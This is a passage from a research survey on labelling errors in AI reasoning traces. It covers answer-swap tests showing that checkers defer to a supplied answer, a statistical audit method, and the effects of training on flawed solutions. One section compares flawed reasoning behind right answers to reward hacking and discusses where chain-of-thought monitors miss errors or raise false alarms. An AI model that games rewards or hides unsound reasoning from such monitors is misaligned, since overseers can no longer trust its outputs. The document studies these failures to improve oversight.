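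For the reverse test, Yeadon and colleagues took 50 sound traces and certified as correct a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58.0 points (interval 45.1 to 69.9). Of the 199 new flags, 165 (82.9%) blamed a step in the middle of the solution instead of the conclusion. The checkers mostly claimed to have found a mistake in reasoning that the reference labels treat as sound, when they could have reported only that the final answer didn't match.

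When a model applies first-error labelling to training data, one wrong reference answer could make it label a sound step and every step after it as bad reasoning.

The table shows the results for each checker. The last three columns are changes in the share of traces flagged, in percentage points.

| Checker | Balanced accuracy without the answer | Own wrong answer certified, compared with true answer | Own wrong answer certified, compared with no answer | Sound trace, wrong answer certified, compared with true answer |
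|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.525 | −19.5 | −18.3 | +20.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.528 | −56.1 | −23.2 | +45.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.540 | −74.4 | −24.4 | +72.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.595 | −81.5 | −58.5 | +66.0 |
| Grok 4.3 | 0.632 | −79.3 | −26.8 | +72.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.795 | −72.0 | −57.3 | +63.3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.844 | −78.7 | −64.1 | +65.8 |

The better checkers were no less influenced by the reference answer. Fable 5 flagged 83.3% of the wrong-answer traces when it had no reference answer, but only 19.2% when it was told that their answers were correct. DeepSeek V4 Flash's flagging rate changed least, but only because it flagged almost everything. Without a reference answer, it flagged 94.5% of all traces, including most of the sound ones.

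An earlier experiment on marking found a similar effect. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026), five models marked 1,151 answers to school and university physics questions. Without a reference solution, the average of the five models' marks differed from the human mark by 12.7% of the available marks. Supplying a correct solution reduced the difference to 8.3%, and supplying a deliberately corrupted one raised it to 31.6%. Some of this effect came from the prompt, which told the models to compare each answer strictly with the supplied solution.

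But models don't always defer to a supplied answer. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models to judge answers to factual questions against a reference that was sometimes wrong. The models were supposed to follow the reference, but often relied on their own knowledge. On one set of science questions, GPT-4o's verdicts matched the reference 98.5% of the time when it was the original, 77.1% when it was a plausible wrong answer, and 49.8% when it was a randomly chosen answer of the same type.

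A checker that ignores a swapped answer may just disbelieve it, so ignoring the answer doesn't show that the checker has read the reasoning. Yeadon and colleagues reduced this problem by using wrong answers that models had given to the same questions. A checker couldn't reject most of these answers at a glance.

### Is it a mistake to use the answer?

If the reference answer is reliable, it is legitimate evidence about whether the trace contains an error. In the physics study, 107 of the 237 traces (45%) contained an error, compared with 24 of the 154 traces with right answers (16%). It is therefore reasonable for a checker to treat an error as less likely when the answers match, and Yeadon and colleagues accept that this reliance isn't necessarily irrational. In the swap test they gave the checkers false information, so relying on it was not in itself a fault.

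This is a strong reply if the question is whether a trace probably contains an error, but a weaker one if the question is whether a particular step is false, because a false equation is still false when the final answer is right. The checkers in the swap test dropped more than half of the errors they had located exactly.

Someone deciding whether to trust a finished solution should use both the answer and a judgement of the reasoning, but needs to know how much that judgement depends on the answer.

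The reply also assumes that the reference answer is right, but the researchers found that 16 of the 99 they reviewed from Humanity's Last Exam were defective. When a model gives the same wrong answer as the key, an ordinary labeller is in the same position as the checkers in the swap test, and the position is reversed when the model produces a sound trace whose answer differs from the key.

A larger review of the same exam suggests that defects are common. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) accepted 668 of the 2,500 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Many revisions were to the question or the worked solution, so these figures don't give the share of wrong answers. But in every subject they revised, defective answers were usually incorrect rather than incomplete or badly formatted.

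### How far the results apply to other labels

The finding about flawed traces that reach the right answer rests on only 24 traces. The lead author settled most of the labels, and few of the traces contained a serious mistake. The swap test is much stronger evidence, because it compares verdicts on identical traces and the effects are large. It measures how sensitive checkers are to a false certificate, but not how well they perform with a reliable one.

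The people and models who made the reference labels could see the reference answers. If this led them to overlook errors in right-answer traces, some of the 130 "sound" traces are flawed. A checker would then be marked wrong for catching such an error without the answer, and marked right for excusing it when given the answer. This could make the study overstate the benefit of certification.

None of the eight checkers was a person. The closest evidence about people comes from *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* by Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026). They took correct solutions to mathematics problems and damaged the reasoning but kept the right answer, by deleting a step, shuffling the steps, removing a fact from the question or substituting a circular argument. None of the graders saw a reference answer.

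The 195 people in the study graded solutions to grade-school problems. They marked down 80.3% of flawed solutions with wrong answers and 74.5% of those with right answers. Nine AI models graded a larger set that also included harder problems. They caught at least 97.4% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers, but between 25.2% and 83.4% of those with right answers. The PRM that Alibaba's Qwen team released, which is not given a reference answer, caught 93.8% of the flawed solutions with wrong answers and 67.8% of those with right answers.

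These gaps don't measure the effect of the answer alone. The wrong-answer solutions contained ordinary mistakes such as bad arithmetic, and the right-answer ones contained missing or disordered steps, which graders may miss or excuse more readily. People caught only about half of the missing steps, and a grader who passes shuffled steps may think a reader can easily put them back in order.

Sun and colleagues tested the effect of the answer more directly. They took flawed solutions with correct final answers that four smaller models had accepted, and added one to each answer. The models then rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of the altered solutions. Rejecting them was correct because the new answers were wrong, but the models had accepted the same flaws when the answers were right.

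A labeller who can't see the reference answer can still see the trace's own answer, and can often work out whether it is right. Yeadon and colleagues also ran a version in which checkers saw a trace one step at a time, with later steps hidden. Balanced accuracy was 0.614, compared with 0.637 when checkers saw the whole trace without the reference answer. The small drop could come from not seeing the conclusion, or from judging every step separately, which gives a checker more chances to raise a false alarm.

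### How to audit a dataset

The same methods can show whether the labels in an existing dataset follow the answer. Yeadon and colleagues recommend including a condition without the answer, reporting right-answer and wrong-answer traces separately, measuring error location as well as detection, and swapping answers. An audit of step labels could go as follows.

1. Draw right-answer and wrong-answer traces separately, preferably one per problem, and have an expert check the reference answers.
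2. Assign two new labellers to each trace at random. Both follow the dataset's written rule, but only one sees the reference answer.
3. Compare their labels separately for right-answer and wrong-answer traces.
4. Give other labellers some of the same traces with a plausible wrong answer in place of the reference answer.
5. Score a program that flags every trace whose answer differs from the reference, and compare the labellers with it.

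Step 2 needs a second labeller because new labels will differ from the original ones even if seeing the answer has no influence. The new labellers may be more careful or understand the rule differently. It is fairer to compare two new labellers who differ only in whether they see the answer.

Some researchers already separate the results as step 3 requires. *PRIME* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check solutions in mathematics and engineering, has a separate subset of traces with right answers but flawed derivations.

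Swapping answers is simple when the labeller is a model. Doing it with people means telling them something false, so they should agree beforehand to a study in which some information may be wrong, and learn the truth afterwards. The resulting labels should stay out of the dataset. The test is pointless for rollout labels, because changing the reference answer changes what counts as success.

With a PRM there is no supplied answer to swap, but auditors can compare how often it catches errors in right-answer and wrong-answer traces.

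### A worked example

The counts in this example are invented. Suppose auditors draw 200 traces with right answers and 100 with wrong answers from a large dataset, each for a different problem. Only one of the two labellers sees the reference answer.

| Which labeller flagged an error | Right-answer traces | Wrong-answer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 18 | 86 |
| Only the blind labeller | 22 | 3 |
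| Only the labeller who saw the answer | 8 | 8 |
| Neither | 152 | 3 |
| Total | 200 | 100 |

On right-answer traces, the blind labellers flagged 40 and the others only 26, while on wrong-answer traces they flagged 89 and the others 94. These differences partly cancel when all 300 traces are combined, so the answer seems to make little difference in the totals, which are 129 for the blind labellers and 120 for the others.

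If seeing the answer had no effect, each labeller should raise the flag in about half of the disagreements. On right-answer traces, the blind labeller raised it in 22 of 30 disagreements, or 73%. The auditors need a confidence interval to see how precise this percentage is.

The usual formula relies on the central limit theorem, which is a poor guide for small samples. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed in simulations that it tends to give intervals that are too narrow. If every result in a sample is the same, the interval even shrinks to nothing. They recommend either a Bayesian interval or the Wilson interval, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also prefers Wilson for yes-or-no results. For *k* cases out of *n*, the 95% Wilson interval is

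(*k* + *z*²/2) / (*n* + *z*²) ± *z* / (*n* + *z*²) × √(*k*(*n* − *k*)/*n* + *z*²/4), with *z* = 1.96.

For 22 out of 30 (73%), this gives an interval of 56% to 86%. Since 50% is outside the interval, the auditors have reasonable evidence that seeing the answer reduced flagging on right-answer traces. On wrong-answer traces, the labeller who saw the answer raised the flag in 8 of 11 disagreements. This is also 73%, but the interval of 43% to 90% includes 50%, so chance could easily explain the result.

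The blind labellers' extra flags could still be false alarms, so the auditors have an expert examine every flagged trace without knowing who flagged it. Suppose the expert confirms an error in 36 of the 48 flagged right-answer traces and in all 97 flagged wrong-answer traces. The three unflagged wrong-answer traces turn out to have sound reasoning and incorrect reference answers. For now, the auditors assume that the 152 unflagged right-answer traces are also sound.

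| | Labellers who saw the answer | Blind labellers | Conclusion-only program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors caught in wrong-answer traces | 94 of 97 | 89 of 97 | 97 of 97 |
| Errors caught in right-answer traces | 20 of 36 | 31 of 36 | 0 of 36 |
| Sound traces flagged | 6 of 167 | 9 of 167 | 3 of 167 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.91 | 0.92 | 0.86 |

The two groups of labellers have almost equal balanced accuracy, and the program's is not far below. The important difference is in the second row, which covers errors in reasoning that reached the right answer. Labellers who saw the answer caught 56% of these errors (interval 40% to 70%), while blind labellers caught 86% (71% to 94%). The dataset's original labellers had also seen the answer, so the dataset probably misses many of these errors.

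Both percentages are likely to be too high, because they leave out errors that neither labeller noticed. To look for these, the expert could read 60 of the 152 right-answer traces that nobody flagged. Even if all 60 are sound, as many as 4.9% of such traces could be flawed. This is the highest rate that would still have a 5% chance of producing no errors in 60 traces:

1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049.

Estimates are less certain when traces are related. In an audit of generated mathematics questions, *VeRA* (2026) reports no errors in 209 variants, which puts the upper limit on the error rate at 1.4%. But some variants came from the same template and could share a mistake. Counting each of the 149 templates once raises the limit to 2.0%. The physics study had three traces per question, so Yeadon and colleagues calculated their intervals by resampling whole questions.

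A swap test can be much smaller if the effect is as large as in that study. Suppose a model labels 40 wrong-answer traces twice. It flags 38 when given the true answer and only 14 when given each trace's own answer instead. If all the changes go in the same direction, the verdict changed on 24 traces (60%, with an interval of 45% to 74%). That estimate is imprecise, but it is enough to show that the labels depend on the answer.

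Measuring how often labellers catch errors behind right answers takes far more traces, because only those with flawed reasoning count. With 24 flawed traces, as in the physics study, a labeller who catches 12 has a confidence interval for their catch rate of 31% to 69%. Narrowing it to about ten points either side takes roughly 90 flawed traces. To find that many, auditors would have to draw about 590 right-answer traces at the physics study's rate of 24 in 154, or about 2,600 at the rate ProcessBench found for grade-school problems.

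## What is lost when minor errors are let through

An audit can show how many errors labellers miss, but the size of the problem also depends on which errors count under the rule. The 24 flawed physics traces are 15.6% of the right-answer traces that Yeadon and colleagues collected, but that share drops quickly as the rule allows more kinds of error.

| False claims that count | Flawed traces | Share of right-answer traces |
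|---|---|---|
| All of them | 24 | 15.6% |
| All except exploratory or repaired ones | 16 | 10.4% |
| Only slips in the main calculation and failures of the argument | 9 | 5.8% |
| Only failures of the argument | 2 | 1.3% |

The last figure is imprecise (95% interval 0.4% to 4.6%) because it is based on two traces. Even so, readers could cite this study as evidence either that about one in six right answers has faulty reasoning or that almost none do.

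The lower figures depend on someone judging how each error relates to the conclusion, as Yeadon and colleagues did when sorting the errors. For example, a wrong factor is harmless only if it cancels later, and someone has to follow it through the rest of the calculation to know whether it does.

The sorting roughly matches how easily other judges noticed the errors. AI checkers that hadn't seen the reference answer flagged traces with repaired errors or false side remarks about 45% of the time, those with slips 57% of the time, and the two with failed arguments 88% of the time.

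In ProcessBench, the share of traces with a right answer that also contain an error rises with problem difficulty, from 3.5% for GSM8K to 18.8% for MATH, 32.2% for OlympiadBench and 51.8% for Omni-MATH. Zheng and colleagues found this pattern for every model that wrote the traces, and no model was notably worse than the rest. The annotators recorded where the first error was but not what role it played, so we can't break these figures down as Yeadon and colleagues did. The Omni-MATH figure could mean that about half of the right answers rest on broken arguments, or most of the errors could be slips like the jellyfish equation.

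*FAPO* (2025), a study of reinforcement learning, used Qwen3-32B to judge traces in which various models reached the right answer, and found unreliable reasoning in 20% to 40% of them.

In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) used computer-generated word problems so that a program could check whether each step used the right quantities. They trained small models from scratch on correct traces only. On problems as long as the longest in training, 0.5% of right answers came with an invalid trace. On the hardest problems, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376). Just over half of those 750 traces were well formed and had correct arithmetic, so the program could detect their errors only by comparing them with the problem.

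This check is stricter than the argument test. In one example, the problem says that each manatee has as many salivary glands as each salt marsh has manatees, and both numbers are 21. A step that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands fails the check, although the total is right. A mathematician could defend the substitution, because the problem says the two numbers are equal. Another 352 of the 750 traces failed because the program couldn't parse them, so the 31.6% includes errors of form as well as errors of reasoning.

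### Scores that depend on the labelling rule

A verifier can also lose points on a benchmark whose labels follow a different rule for what counts as an error. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues suspect this is why their verifier did poorly on ProcessBench, where a true but unjustified step isn't always an error.

Their results fit this explanation. Training raised the verifier's score from 48.2 to 74.7 on their own benchmark and from 37.1 to 72.8 on Hard2Verify, a set of difficult proofs. On ProcessBench, the score rose only from 74.3 to 74.9. In a separate, longer run, the verifier reached 78.7 and 79.0 on the first two benchmarks but only 72.6 on ProcessBench. Someone who looked only at ProcessBench would conclude that training had barely improved the verifier.

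During the longer run, the number of flags the verifier placed before ProcessBench's reference step rose from 158 after 532 updates to 236 after 1,282 and 379 after 1,332. Nearly two-thirds of the increase came in the last 50 updates, just after the researchers had switched to their filtered dataset. The filter had removed purely formal failures, which raised the share of errors that were unjustified assumptions from about a fifth to about a third. Training on more of these errors could well have led the verifier to flag more of them.

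Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues have not tested their explanation directly, and say that an audit of the early flags would settle it. Some of those flags are probably false alarms, because the model that checked their labels had marked many supposedly unjustified steps as sound. Others may be errors that the ProcessBench annotators missed, but the benchmark penalises both equally.

### Training on flawed solutions

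If models can learn from imperfect reasoning, excusing small errors in training data may do little harm. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) tested this by fine-tuning small models on solutions from different sources. A model with 2 billion parameters solved 17% of the MATH test problems after training on human-written solutions. It solved 23% after training on a larger model's traces that reached the right answer, and 19% after training on that model's traces that reached a wrong one. On GSM8K, training on the wrong-answer traces gave a slightly higher score than training on the right-answer ones (40% compared with 38%).

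Chandra and colleagues give two explanations. The first is that text written by a related model is closer to what the small model would write, so it is easier to learn from. When they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions, accuracy rose from 17% to 20%. The second is that wrong-answer traces contain many sound steps. The researchers read ten of these traces from the larger model, and six had only minor problems.

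They then had the larger model write thoroughly flawed solutions, with made-up formulas and false lemmas, and mixed these in different proportions with traces that reached the right answer.

| Share of thoroughly flawed traces | MATH accuracy after training |
|---|---|
| None | 23% |
| 25% | 18% |
| 50% | 14% |
| 75% | 12% |
| 100% | 8% |

Training only on flawed traces made the model worse than it was before training, when it solved 12% of the problems without seeing worked examples. Correctness mattered more on Countdown, where the solver must combine given numbers to reach an exact target. The same small model reached 36% on that task with right-answer traces and 16% with wrong-answer ones.

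These results support tolerating traces with local slips, but not traces whose whole argument fails. Chandra and colleagues never compared the same traces with and without their slips, so the results don't show that slips are harmless. They also measured success almost entirely by final answers, so a model could have learned bad reasoning habits without scoring lower.

In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained models to find paths through mazes, using the record of a standard search algorithm as the trace. For some models they swapped the traces between mazes, so the steps were unrelated to the problem. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on unfamiliar kinds of maze.

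Swapping traces was more harmful in the word problems that Puduppully and colleagues used. On problems of familiar length, a model trained on swapped traces answered 82% correctly, compared with 88% for a model trained to give only the answer. On longer problems, the model trained on swapped traces scored about 17%, close to the 15% it would have scored by always answering zero. Training on correct traces gave scores between 58% and 83% on the same problems.

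Puduppully and colleagues put the opening of each training trace, about a fifth of its text, into random order. On problems somewhat longer than those in training, the resulting model still scored 83.9%, compared with 83.3% for the model trained on clean traces. When 29% of the text was scrambled, accuracy fell to 43.5%, far above the 18.0% for a model that wrote no trace. None of the traces written by the models trained on scrambled text passed the validity check.

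A trace can therefore help a model reach the right answer without being a valid argument for it. The experiments used small models on artificial tasks, and the researchers warn against applying the figures directly to the most capable models. But the results undermine a common defence of lenient labels, that the reasoning must be good enough if the trained model's answers are right.

### Whether the answer depends on the faulty step

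Researchers can test whether a particular step matters by changing it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took traces that had reached right answers, put an error into one step, deleted everything after it and had the model continue. For Google's Gemma-2-9B, changing a number or operation led to a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on grade-school problems, but in 64.5% on a harder set of multistep arithmetic problems.

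Adding one to a number caused about as many wrong answers as doubling it and adding three, with a difference of no more than four percentage points on either set of problems. The size of a numerical error is therefore a poor guide for labellers deciding whether its effect is minor, at least for a model of this kind. Errors early in the trace led to wrong answers more often (33.5%) than errors near the end (22.5%).

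The effect also depends on the model. On a collection of hard reasoning tasks, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 trained specifically for reasoning carried the inserted error into its answer in 16.8% of cases, compared with 40.9% for Gemma. As with rollout labels, an error that one model recovers from may lead another to the wrong answer.

Jia and Mu inserted the errors themselves and tested only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on questions those models could already answer. Their percentages therefore don't measure how often natural slips cause wrong answers, but they suggest that a habit of excusing slips, formed on easy problems where it is mostly safe, could do harm on hard ones.

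When a model reaches the right answer after an error, it has sometimes explicitly identified the error. When Gemma got the right answer on the grade-school problems, though, it usually continued as if the altered step weren't there, so the answer depended little on that step.

A labeller may also excuse the wrong error. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* that a faulty step can look reasonable and cause a visible problem only later. Their method checks whether the earlier steps support each step, and whether that step supports the next one. If a step passes only the first check, the method splits that part of the trace into smaller steps and checks again. If the problem remains, it searches the trace for the most likely source.

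In the trace about the leaking boat, for example, the jump from 1.6 litres to 16 looks like a misplaced decimal point. Someone who passed the trace because the error looked like a slip would also have passed the false rate several lines earlier.

### Readers who reuse the reasoning

An error that doesn't make the answer wrong can still harm a reader who uses the reasoning for something else. In an example from Chandra and colleagues, a student must choose four courses from English, Algebra, Geometry, History, Art and Latin, including English and at least one mathematics course. The trace divides the choices into three cases, counts three ways for each, and gets the correct answer, 9.

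Only the first case is right. It covers students who take both mathematics courses and one of the other three subjects. The second and third cases should cover students who take one mathematics course and two of the other subjects, but they also include two mathematics courses, so they count the same choices again. The total is still right because there happen to be three ways to choose two subjects from three, just as there are three ways to choose one.

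If the school adds Music, the correct total becomes 4 + 6 + 6 = 16, but a reader who copies the trace's method will get 4 + 4 + 4 = 12. Chandra and colleagues judged that four of ten right-answer traces from one model were fundamentally flawed, as were two of ten from another. These samples are tiny, but they suggest that such cases aren't rare.

The physics errors would affect readers in different ways. An error that is later corrected wastes little more than the reader's time, if the reader gets as far as the correction. The false remark about a fixed wavelength would mislead someone who wanted to know the wave's phase. A reader who reuses only one half of the calculation in which two wrong factors cancel will end up with a wrong formula. A labeller can often tell whether a mistake matters to the question asked, but can't know what else a reader will use the working for.

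Leniency is much harder to justify for proofs, because readers want the argument itself. On a set of Olympiad proofs, the verifier that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained on PRM800K accepted about 79%, although human graders had given full marks to only about 30%. When it had to pick one of 16 proofs, its choice was fully correct 33.2% of the time, compared with 32.4% for a random choice. The verifier trained on stricter labels did a little better, at 35.9%, even though it had scored lower on ProcessBench. PRM800K consists of solutions with final answers, so the unfamiliar proof format may partly explain the first verifier's poor result.

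### Overseers looking for unsound methods

Some AI safety researchers want to oversee models by having one model check another's written reasoning for signs of trouble. Yeadon and colleagues compare a flawed reasoning trace with a right answer to reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In both cases the output looks acceptable but the process is wrong. However, the 15.6% is not an estimate of hidden misconduct. Yeadon and colleagues caution that their traces contained ordinary mistakes, most of which the conclusion did not depend on, and that no model had been trying to evade a checker.

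Excusing errors because the answer is right is especially risky for an overseer, since these are the failures that can't be seen in the output. AI checkers readily did this in the experiment with certified answers.

But an overseer that flags every false statement may be no more useful. When checkers read the physics traces one step at a time, as they would have to when supervising a model at work, the weakest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, raised a false alarm on about 82% of the sound traces and found the exact first error in only 28% of the flawed ones. Claude Fable 5 raised a false alarm on about 3% of the sound traces. Strict checking is practical for an overseer only if the checker can avoid constant false alarms.

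Jia and Mu identify a more basic difficulty, which is that oversight is most informative on the tasks where there is least time to act. On easy tasks, the answer often doesn't depend on the written steps, so an error in them may be a false alarm, and a trace without errors may hide what the model did instead. On hard tasks, the answer does depend on the steps, but the overseer has to catch an error before the model builds on it.

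Good results on familiar tasks may not carry over either. Puduppully and colleagues trained models only on valid traces, and the models had no reason to conceal anything, yet their traces became much less reliable as the problems got longer. Nearly a third of the right answers to the longest problems came with unsound reasoning, so an overseer who had learned from the shorter problems to expect sound reasoning behind right answers would have been wrong about them.

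### The cost of strict marking

Careful marking takes a lot of skilled work. Going by the percentages published for ProcessBench, experts did about 11,900 separate readings of the traces that Zheng and colleagues kept, and roughly 7,000 more of the traces they discarded. Yeadon and colleagues had physicists label only 174 of their 237 traces because they lacked the resources for the rest.

A lenient rule doesn't always save time, though. Under the answer test, a labeller can often pass a trace with the right answer after glancing at the last line. But to excuse an error under the argument test, the labeller has to find it and work out what depends on it, which takes longer than marking the step wrong.

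The more serious objection is that strict marking may make a model explore less. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* counts a trace that contains an error as erroneous however it continues, so a solver gets no credit for finding and repairing a mistake. A model trained on such labels could learn to stick to safe, obvious steps, although hard problems often require trying something that doesn't work.

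Some indirect evidence suggests that exploratory traces are worth keeping. *Hint Tuning* (2026) compares a model trained on 1,000 traces with one trained on only the 421 that reached right answers. The excluded traces were mainly long attempts at difficult problems. The model trained on the full set learned to spend more effort on harder problems, and the other largely did not. However, the full set was more than twice as large, which could explain some of the difference. The filter was also based on final answers, so the result supports keeping wrong-answer traces rather than excusing false steps.

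Rewarding only the steps can also fail. In *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026), a very small model rewarded only for its process often contradicted itself, with steps that looked plausible individually but didn't fit together. Models rewarded for both steps and answers made fewer catastrophic errors. A labeller who judges each step in isolation could miss contradictions between steps, however strict the rule is.

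Leniency also causes problems in reinforcement learning, because every right answer gets the full reward, however the model reached it. Valmeekam and colleagues found that this kind of training made their maze models more accurate but did not make their traces more valid, and sometimes made the traces less valid. In an example from *PAPO* (2026), a model trained on outcomes alone had to count the positive integer solutions of an equation. It rejected the correct solution *x* = 1, *y* = 2 because 1 was supposedly "not a positive integer in the context of the circle's radius". A model also rewarded for its reasoning found all four solutions. This is a single example chosen by the researchers, but it shows how a habit of inventing justifications can eventually produce a wrong answer.

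Outcome rewards can reward shaky reasoning and penalise promising reasoning. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) cut traces off near the end and had models write new endings. Some traces that had originally reached the right answer, especially short ones, now led to wrong answers, while many that had originally reached a wrong answer now led to the right one. However, a failed second attempt doesn't prove that the earlier steps were unsound, for the same reason that rollout labels are unreliable.

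The right balance between strict and lenient labelling may change as a model improves. According to *FAPO*, flawed traces with right answers help early in training, when a model can rarely solve a problem properly and can learn even from a lucky success. Later, rewarding them can keep the model reasoning unreliably. In the paper's experiments, accuracy rose steadily, but the share of right answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.
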